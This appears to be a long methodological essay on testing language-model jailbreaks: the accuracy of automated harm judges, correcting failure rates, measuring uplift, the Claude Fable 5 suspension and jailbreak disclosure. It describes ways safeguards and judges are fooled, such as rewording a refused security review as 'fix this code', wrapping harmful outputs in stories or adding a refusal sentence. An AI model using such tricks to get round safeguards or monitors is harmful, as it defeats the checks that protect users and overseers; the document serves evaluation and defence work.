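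In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier paper's claim that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. That paper had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues read complete outputs, they found mostly vague or incoherent text.

They then paid five people to rate 1,361 outputs from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and compared nine automated judges with the median human rating. The table shows seven of the judges. The average error is in points on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect match).

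| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the target refused | +35 | −0.29 |
| Language model asked how harmful the output is | +21 | 0.16 |
| Language model asked about ethical, legal or safety violations | +15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +1 | 0.82 |
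| StrongREJECT's rubric | +1 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching exaggerated the jailbreaks' success and, worse, tended to rank them in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found a likely reason when they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the requests without them. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that only checks for refusals therefore gives high scores to jailbreaks that make a model's answers useless.

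The StrongREJECT rubric asks a language model whether the target refused, and how specific and how convincing the output is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two range from 0 to 1. A refusal or an answer with no content scores 0. A made-up answer can still score well if it is detailed and confident, because the score doesn't measure whether the answer would work in practice.

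The team tested its own judge on its own data, which usually inflates a judge's score. But HarmBench's classifier, built by other researchers, did almost as well.

### Judges that miss real harm

Other judges make a model look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) gave four trained classifiers 100 outputs, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. They also had a language model rewrite the outputs as stories with the same content. A human annotator agreed that the rewriting hadn't changed which outputs were harmful.

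| Classifier | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed | Missed when written as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 outputs, so small differences mean little. But the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful outputs when they were written as stories, and a common type of jailbreak asks the model for a story. WildGuard had the best results on the original outputs, but it missed every harmful one when the researchers put harmless text before and after it.

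Language models used as graders can miss most harmful outputs. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran HarmBench's classifier and three small language models on the same 596 outputs, about 45% of which human annotators had labelled harmful. The published error rates imply that the classifier labelled 53% of the outputs harmful, while the language models labelled 36%, 8% and 3% harmful.

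Those three models are tiny by current standards, and Gao gave them one short prompt without trying to improve it, so a leading model would probably do much better. When Gao added a single sentence of refusal before harmful outputs that the models had caught, they changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of those outputs. The sentence also misled a human annotator twice in a sample of 80. The automated judges in Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 had a different task, deciding whether the model had noticed that it was being tested, but there too every disagreement with a human was a miss by the judge.

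### The same judge with different instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of a grading prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same outputs from six models on HarmBench's 400 requests. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13% to 38% depending on the version. Changes in phrasing alone, such as "senior AI safety evaluator" instead of "seasoned content safety specialist", moved the rate by up to 20 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2 points.

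Models with similar scores often swapped ranks, but DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every version. Most of the instability came from requests about copyright, where the rate moved by 40 points. In every other category it moved by 5 points or less, so testers can avoid much of this problem by leaving copyright out. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which version was right.

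Writing a better definition of harm may not help if the judge doesn't apply it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their existing one. So if a tester tells a judge to count only detailed instructions as failures, it might still flag anything unpleasant.

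Judges seem to grade more accurately when they break the decision into smaller questions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two human-labelled sets of outputs. It ran five of them on the same underlying model so that only the grading method differed. The best judge, JADES, splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. StrongREJECT's rubric came second on both sets. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was among the weakest.

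Its results also show why accuracy is a poor summary. On the second set it was 85.5% accurate, but a judge that called everything harmless would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 outputs were harmful. About a third of the outputs that JailbreakBench's judge flagged were harmless.

### Why published error rates don't carry over

HarmBench's classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's study, 88% on Mu's first set and 83% in the test by Eiras and colleagues. On one part of the data that Schwinn and colleagues collected, it was 45% accurate, which is worse than random guessing.

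The difference comes largely from which outputs were graded. Schwinn and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and obtained human labels for 6,642 outputs. They labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT's trained classifier had flagged, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Plain refusals are the easiest outputs to grade, and they make up most of the outputs in many tests. The four judges they tested did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. A tester whose model mostly refuses in plain words should expect much better accuracy.

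Their labels still give reason for caution when grading the outputs of heavily attacked models. The human annotators rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs (22%) as harmful, even though they counted partial and factually wrong answers as harmful. (The paper prints 78%, apparently because two percentages were swapped.)

Adding more judges may not solve this. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

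### What judge errors do to a failure rate

The effect on the failure rate depends on the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) and on the true failure rate, α. Real failures make up α of the outputs and harmless outputs the remaining 1 − α, so the share that the judge flags is

observed ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose a model fails on 5% of 2,000 requests, and the judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 95 of the 100 failures and 190 of the 1,900 harmless outputs. Two thirds of the 285 flagged outputs are therefore harmless, and the tester reports a failure rate of about 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

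The same judge can also understate the failure rate. If the model's true failure rate were 90%, the observed rate would be 86.5%. This judge's two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 67%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it, which makes safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are.

Comparisons go wrong when the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail on half of all requests and a judge that is 80% accurate on each.

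| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made the same mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own writing, which is a reason not to use one of the tested models as the judge.

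### Correcting the rate, and when that fails

Solving the equation for α gives

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the correction gives (14.25% − 10%) / (95% − 10%) = 5%, the true rate. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and provides a confidence interval.

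Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful). Precision depends on how common failures are, so it has to be measured on the same test. The judge in the example has a precision of 33% when 5% of outputs are failures, but 89% when 45% are, as in Gao's data. Multiplying the observed 14% by 89% would give a rate of nearly 13%. This method also ignores failures the judge missed.

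The inverted formula works only if the judge flags real failures more often than harmless outputs. If TPR and FPR are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if they are close, it greatly magnifies small errors. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, one extra percentage point in the observed rate adds ten points to the corrected one, so the formula can't make up for a judge that inaccurate.

It also fails when the error rates come from a different mix of outputs, as they did in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), which tested eight open-weight models. Compared with human labels, its judge flagged 37.9% of harmless outputs and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. Across the benchmark, the judge flagged 11.1% of outputs for plain requests and 18.7% for jailbroken ones. Putting these figures into the formula gives true failure rates of −59% and −42%.

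A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless outputs would flag more than 11.1% of all outputs, unless it flagged harmful ones even less often. The judge must therefore have flagged harmless outputs far less often in the benchmark than in the labelled sample. That sample came from 15 requests, all under attack, and probably contained more outputs that were hard to grade. Rounding the negative rates up to zero would hide this mismatch and produce a perfect safety score.

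Maple and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, so they grade each model relative to a reference model. That helps only if the judge makes similar errors on every model, which they acknowledge may not be true. Three models looked safer under attack than without it. The models may have resisted the attacks, or the judge may have failed to decode some of the outputs.

The formula applies to single outputs, so testers can't use it directly on a best-of-K rate. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs, independently each time, a model that never fails has a 99.5% chance of at least one flag in 50 tries. When Schwinn and colleagues compared attacks on one small model, an attack that relied on many tries looked strongest, but it came last once they corrected for precision. For best-of-K rates, a person should read the flagged outputs for each request that counts as broken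 until they find a harmful one or have read them all.

### A one-day check with 200 hand labels

A tester with 200 outputs or fewer can read them all and do without an automated judge. With more, the following check takes most of a day:

1. Write the rubric before reading any outputs from the test. It should settle the awkward cases, including empty outputs, refusals followed by instructions, and invented answers. Maple and colleagues score separately whether an output treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives actionable help, because an output can condemn a crime and still explain it.
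2. Try the rubric on about 20 practice outputs with a colleague, and rewrite it where you disagree. Then fix the judge's instructions and use them for every model.
3. Have a script draw 100 random outputs from each model, including ones the judge didn't flag. Shuffle them together and hide the judge's verdicts and the models' names.
4. Label all 200. At a minute each, this takes a little over three hours. If possible, the colleague should label 40 of them independently. In the MLCommons benchmark, nine people did this for 40 outputs and reached an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on its two parts.
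5. Count the judge's errors separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a May 2026 paper on correcting judge scores, advises against sharing one set of error rates between models without a good reason.

Suppose a tester sends 500 jailbroken requests to a new model and to its rival, once each, and gets these results:

| | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge, out of 500 | 165 (33%) | 120 (24%) |
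| Harmful, out of 100 hand-labelled | 20 | 25 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flagged | 18 of 20 (TPR 90%) | 20 of 25 (TPR 80%) |
| Harmless outputs that the judge flagged | 12 of 80 (FPR 15%) | 3 of 75 (FPR 4%) |
| Corrected failure rate | 24% | 26% |
| 95% interval for the corrected rate | 13–36% | 18–36% |

For the new model, the corrected figure is (33% − 15%) / (90% − 15%), or 24%. In the judge's raw figures, the rival is 9 points ahead, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of 500 requests. After the correction, the gap disappears and the test can't rank the two models.

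The intervals use the method from Lee and colleagues, which accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the test. They are wide because the error rates come from few outputs. If the judge catches 18 of 20 failures, its TPR could easily be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

The hand labels alone also give a failure rate, because the tester chose which outputs to label at random. The rate is 20% for the new model (95% interval 13–29%) and 25% for the rival (18–34%). Both intervals are narrower than the corrected ones, so the tester should use the hand-labelled rates as the main result and report the judge's figures beside them. This would change with a better judge, because with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%, the corrected interval would be narrower.

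Random samples work less well when failures are rare. If a model fails 5% of the time, 100 outputs will contain only about five failures, and a judge that catches all five could still have a TPR below 60%. The tester can instead draw 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs and weight each group's failure rate by the group's size. Suppose the judge flagged 60 of 500 outputs, and the tester finds harm in 30 of the 50 flagged ones and 1 of the 50 unflagged ones. The estimate is then 60% of 60 plus 2% of 440, or about 45 failures, a rate of 9%. This estimate is rough because about nine of the 45 failures are extrapolated from a single unflagged output.

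A tester who has time to read only the flagged outputs can still report a minimum failure rate. If the judge flagged 60 of 500 outputs and a person confirmed 36 of them, the model failed on at least 7% of requests. This kind of check, which Cisco's team used in its follow-up paper, removes false alarms but can't find harmful outputs that the judge missed.

Readers of someone else's test usually have no labels, but they can estimate the true failure rate by trying plausible error rates for the judge. If a report gives a failure rate of 30%, and the judge's true positive rate is probably between 80% and 100% and its false positive rate between 5% and 15%, the true failure rate is between 18% and 33%.

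## Judge whether a harmful answer would help anyone

A working jailbreak proves only that the model complied, but when a judge labels the output "harmful", readers may also assume that the answer was correct and gave somebody help they couldn't easily have got elsewhere.

A test purchase has the same gap. A shop that sells cider to a fifteen-year-old has broken the law, but the sale hardly changes what he can drink if his parents leave their drinks cabinet unlocked.

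Suppose a model complies with 12 of 50 harmful requests, and the tester follows up those 12 answers:

| Question | Answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Did the model comply? | 12 |
| Is the answer correct and complete enough to use? | 7 |
| Does it add anything to what older public models and an hour of searching provide? | 1 |

The 24% attack success rate is the right measure of how well the safeguards held. Only one answer, or 2% of the requests, supports a claim that the model gave attackers something new. Most quick tests measure only what is in the top row, so their conclusions should be limited to how well the safeguards held.

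Some outputs do harm without teaching anyone anything, such as encouragement to a suicidal user or a racist message to a named person. For these requests, the tester only needs to check whether the model complied. It doesn't matter whether other chatbots would have done the same. When the danger comes from knowledge or skill, as with weapons and hacking, the tester also needs to check whether the answer is correct and provides uplift.

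### Jailbroken answers can be wrong

Outsiders can rarely check whether a weapon recipe works. Most of them lack the expertise, and nobody should check one by following it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes a way round this. The researchers made models refuse questions that have known answers, such as school maths problems, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. The same model without the added refusals supplies the baseline:

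jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / baseline accuracy

The researchers calculated accuracy only from questions where the jailbreak got an answer. Otherwise a jailbreak that often got no answer would look the same as one that often got wrong answers.

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of the questions right. A jailbreak gets it to answer 80% of the questions, and 45% of those answers are right. The jailbreak tax is 50%, and the attacker gets a correct answer to only 36% of the questions, although the attack success rate is 80%.

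The worst jailbreak cut accuracy on maths questions by as much as 92%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make answers worse.

Discounting every jailbreak on these grounds would be a mistake. The tax varies between jailbreaks, and skilled attackers can look for one with a low tax. The UK AI Security Institute's testers have found universal jailbreaks, which by their definition must produce accurate answers. The tax also compares a model's jailbroken accuracy only with its own normal accuracy. With a 20% tax, a model that is normally right 90% of the time is still right 72% of the time, which may be better than anything else the attacker can use.

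A quick tester can use this idea on launch day with 50 harmless questions from the same field that have known answers, sending each once plainly and once inside the jailbreak. If the number of correct answers falls from 45 to 20 with the jailbreak, the harmful answers are probably unreliable too. The check is imperfect because the model may still resist harmful questions and answer them less well than harmless ones.

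### What experts and trials add

A specialist can spot the missing step or wrong quantity that makes a confident-sounding answer useless. Biologists reported 46 potential jailbreaks in GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI judged only three to be of practical use for a weapon, though it was assessing its own model.

Experts can also help judge uplift. A tester could give a specialist an unlabelled mix of ten jailbroken answers and ten compiled from an older model and ordinary searches. If the specialist rates both groups as equally useful, the tester has no evidence that the new model adds anything. For biological or chemical weapons, outsiders shouldn't share such answers and should leave this step to the developer or a government institute.

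An expert can only estimate how much a novice would gain. Researchers measure the gain with a controlled uplift trial. They usually assign people at random to two groups that attempt the same task, one with the model and the other with existing tools such as internet search. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, distinguishes these trials from tests of the model alone.

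Two trials from 2025 show how much a model's help depends on the task. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

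The laboratory trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the true effect of having a model could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The people with language models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though chance could explain that gap.

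Neither method can be completed on launch day. A specialist may need an hour or more to assess one long answer, and many specialists have clients or employers who would object to the work. A trial requires recruiting and training participants, getting ethical approval, and designing a task that is realistic without being dangerous. The laboratory work took from June to August 2025, and by the time the results came out the following year, newer models had replaced the ones in the trial. Testers with one day can still compare the new model's outputs with those of older models. The lack of an agreed comparison of this kind contributed to an unusually expensive dispute in June 2026.

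### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The main events took three weeks:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.
- **12 June:** The US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
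- **15 June:** Security professionals published an open letter that called for an end to the controls.
- **26 June:** The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed the finding with the White House by phone. Amazon hadn't published the report. The fullest public account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion.

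Moussouris describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to "fix this code" instead, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

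Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may refer to the same thing, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

### What each side had right

The government gave little explanation for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, wrote that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reportedly reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American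 researchers had done.

That reasoning deserves more credit than it got. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and researchers had got past one of them within three days. An official who learned this on a Friday couldn't know whether the next bypass would open up much more. But nobody had shown that this bypass gave access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 worrying. The government also didn't apply the controls to OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities.

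Amazon's researchers showed that Fable 5 refused a task under one description and did much of the same work under another, which is worth reporting to the developer however useful the output was. Kahn also points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the patches to locate flaws. As of 15 June, it was unclear why Amazon had run the test or when it had first contacted Anthropic. Amazon has a commercial interest in Anthropic's models because it sells access to them through its cloud service, but it also competes with them by developing its own.

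Moussouris's main objection was that the request was legitimate. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She wrote that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed". If she meant that nobody could block the specific technique, she was wrong, because Anthropic's new classifier does block it. But the classifier also raises more false alarms on harmless coding, so she was right that blocking the technique would hinder legitimate work.

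The open letter, organized by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had about 100 signers by 15 June. It argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 could review code similarly. Many signers used such models at work, so they were qualified to judge what was already available. Moussouris had read Amazon's report, but she said the colleagues who signed with her hadn't, so their signatures don't independently confirm what Fable 5 had done.

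Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a partisan Democrat, had worsened tensions and might have triggered the controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI export controls may be justified, questioned whether these were based on objective security concerns.

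### What the comparison with weaker models settled

Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. On 30 June it published more detailed results, in which many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested also reproduced the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic named eight of them, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

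Anthropic had an interest in this result, since its newest product was off the market. It chose the models and ran the test, and it didn't publish the prompts, the outputs or the number of tries each model got. If the weaker models needed 50 tries and Fable 5 needed one, or if they received hints about where to look, Fable 5 still saved the attacker some work. But Anthropic was working with Amazon and the government at the time, and both had the report and could have repeated the comparison, so a false claim about eight named models would have been risky.

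Amazon could have run the same comparison before its report reached the White House. Moussouris says Amazon had already included one Opus model, though she doesn't describe its output. Adding GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would have taken an afternoon, since the code and prompts already existed. This would have shown whether the outputs in the report gave attackers anything new. If all the models had produced the same exploit demonstration, Amazon could have reported that the safeguard had failed but that the output was already available elsewhere.

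It would not have settled whether the same technique could get more dangerous help out of Fable 5. If Haiku 4.5 can exploit a flaw, that flaw is too easy a test to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, and its comparison supports this for the outputs in the report. Somebody would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models miss to find out whether the conclusion holds more generally.

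| Older models | New model, jailbroken | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Finds it | No uplift on this flaw, and no information about harder ones |
| Miss the flaw | Finds it | Uplift on this flaw |
| Miss the flaw | Misses it | No uplift found at this level of difficulty |

No comparison could have settled the policy question of how much risk justifies withdrawing a product. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every model has some. That follows if the rule covers every narrow jailbreak of every model, but the argument is less convincing if the rule covers only models whose safeguards restrict exceptional abilities, which may be closer to what the government had in mind.

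### A comparison for launch day

For a quick test, the comparison only has to cover the outputs the tester plans to publish. The tester sends the same requests to two or three older, widely available models, and someone else uses a search engine to look for the answers for a fixed time, such as an hour per request. Three choices can distort the result.

**Plain requests or jailbreaks.** The tester should send the older models the plain request first. If one answers, anyone could have gotten the answer without a jailbreak. If an older model also needs a jailbreak, the attacker has to find that one too, and the tester is comparing two models whose safeguards have been bypassed.

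**Equal effort.** The older models should get as many tries as the new one.

Attackers can use more than one tool, so a tester needs to compare the new model with all the alternatives together. Suppose a tester has 20 software flaws. One older model finds 10 of them, another finds 9, and together they find 14. The jailbroken new model finds 15, including 13 of those 14. Compared with the better older model alone, it seems to add five flaws, but an attacker who already has both older models gains only two.

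The tester should state what they compared and when: "On 10 June, neither of two older models produced this answer in ten tries, and we didn't find it in an hour of searching." This doesn't prove the answer is unavailable, because a specialist may know where to look.

This check can also save testers embarrassment. Another researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in launch week. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Some prompts may have been rerouted to Opus 4.8, though the article doesn't confirm this. The researcher could have tested both objections before publication by logging the model name and running a few searches.

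### A scale for severity

During the dispute, the government, Amazon and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how serious the finding was. Software security has one for flaws in programs, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

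The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other public tools or models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many tasks |
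| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Many retries and skilled prompting | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum gives one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. People can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is informational, however easy and well known the technique is.

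Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used free logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it. Since the same output can get a different rating when the baseline changes, a severity rating needs a date, and an old one may no longer hold.

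Based on Anthropic's comparison, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, so the scale would rate the event that shut down Fable 5 as informational or not much higher. That rating may well be right, but it supports Anthropic's side of a recent dispute, and Anthropic led the drafting of the scale.

Another limit is that the scale adds up its axes, so a public, easy technique that gives modest help could score as high as a secret, difficult one that gives expert help, though the two may not deserve the same response. Publishing a technique also raises its discoverability, which may raise its level even though the model hasn't changed. The scale covers only cybersecurity. Its definition of capability gain would transfer fairly easily to biology or chemistry, but its examples and scoring rules would not.

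The scale also leaves open who does the scoring, which may matter more than how the score is calculated. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that developers listen when his organization, FAR.AI, reports jailbreaks, but that they dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale gives both sides the same terms, but if only the developer applies it, an outsider who disagrees is not much better off.

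The Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft, as might be expected, since Anthropic and the partners it named are all Forum members. The overlap suggests that the large developers are settling on counterfactual uplift as a central measure of severity, but it isn't evidence that people outside the industry have agreed to it.

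Outsiders can already use the four axes as a checklist. A tester with one day can usually report the number of tries, whether the technique was already public, and how many different tasks it worked on. Capability gain takes the most work to score, and a tester who hasn't compared the output with anything should leave it blank.

### Can every developer point to the weakest rival?

If testers measure harm against what other models already provide, one careless developer can lower the standard for all the others. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 for $58, so another developer could argue that its own jailbroken model adds no harm because anyone can get the same answers from Grok. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which developers could take as a warning or use to excuse their own weak safeguards.

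The argument is correct about a single model. If an attacker can get a working answer from Grok for $58, blocking the same answer elsewhere won't stop them. But the argument fails when every developer uses it. Suppose three models give the same dangerous answer when jailbroken, and it isn't available anywhere else. Each model has no counterfactual uplift, because an attacker could use either of the others, and each developer can cite the other two in its defense, even though removing all three would make the answer unavailable.

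A developer can excuse a harmful answer by pointing to its own products. Five of the eight models Anthropic named in its comparison were its own earlier releases. The results from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are better evidence that the ability was available elsewhere. Kimi is the most useful for judging the export controls, because a US order can't withdraw a Chinese model from the rest of the world.

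Anthropic builds the same kind of comparison into its safeguards. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and treats the ones they can find as low-risk. This makes sense for defenders, who would otherwise lose a useful tool while attackers kept theirs. But it also means Anthropic will consider fewer requests dangerous as rival models improve, even if defences don't get any better.

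The baseline can drift even if no rival is careless. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common kind of assessment that infers a new model's risk by comparing it with models already evaluated. If each of ten successive models gives attackers 10% more help than the one before, every comparison with the previous model shows a small increase, but the tenth model gives 2.6 times as much help as the model that preceded the first. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

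A fixed baseline prevents the drift but becomes outdated. A model that finds Log4Shell would still look alarming when compared with the tools of 2021. Testers can report both what the answer adds to the best tools available on the day of the test and what it adds to ordinary search and reference works without any AI model. If an answer adds a great deal to what a search engine gives but nothing to what current models give, the whole group of models has a problem, and withdrawing this one would achieve little.

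Developers' own rules can also include a standard that doesn't depend on rivals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and such frameworks set ability levels above which a model needs extra safeguards. If a developer has promised to block a certain kind of request, an outsider who gets an answer to one has shown that the safeguard failed, even if Grok would have answered too. The tester should report that failure under the developer's own rule and state the uplift in a separate sentence.

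## Publish the prompts or withhold them

A tester should publish all the prompts if none of them are dangerous. Deciding how much to publish is harder when they include a jailbreak that still works.

If the tester withholds the prompts, nobody else can repeat the test. Readers can't check whether the tester kept only the requests that made the model look bad, or whether a fix the developer announces has worked. But publishing the prompts lets anybody use the attack until the developer blocks it, and the developer can't block it on weights that people have already downloaded.

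Disclosure can also lead to a poor fix, because a developer who has the exact wording of an attack can block that wording without fixing the underlying weakness. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, gives software developers the same warning. After such a patch, an attacker only has to replace the few steps of the attack that the developer blocked.

A tester can check for this by temporarily holding back some prompts. Suppose 20 prompts use the same technique, and the tester sends the developer 10 of them. If none of those 10 works after the fix but 8 of the other 10 still do, the developer has probably blocked the wording of the prompts it received but not the technique. The tester can then send the rest.

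### Caution or commercial secrecy

Some testers keep prompts secret because the prompts are worth money. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reported a case from ordinary software security in which a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets and a judge ordered an iPhone exploit offline. The suit treated the exploit as valuable property, which is a separate reason for secrecy from the danger to iPhone owners.

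Firms that test AI models can have the same incentive. While Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, which pays outsiders who report flaws, announced that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for the model, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN calls the 11 a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short, so the drop from 91 may exaggerate how much safer the new model was. Readers would also need the list of attacks to know whether all three models faced the same ones. But the post recommends 0DIN's own scanner for this kind of test, and a firm that sells tests based on a private list loses an advantage by publishing it.

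Readers can't see a tester's motives for withholding prompts, but they can check what else the report leaves out. The number of attempts, the scoring rules and the results for each topic are no use to an attacker, so safety is no reason to withhold them. SPLX also had little safety reason to leave out its basic system prompt for GPT-5, since that prompt was supposed to make the model safer.

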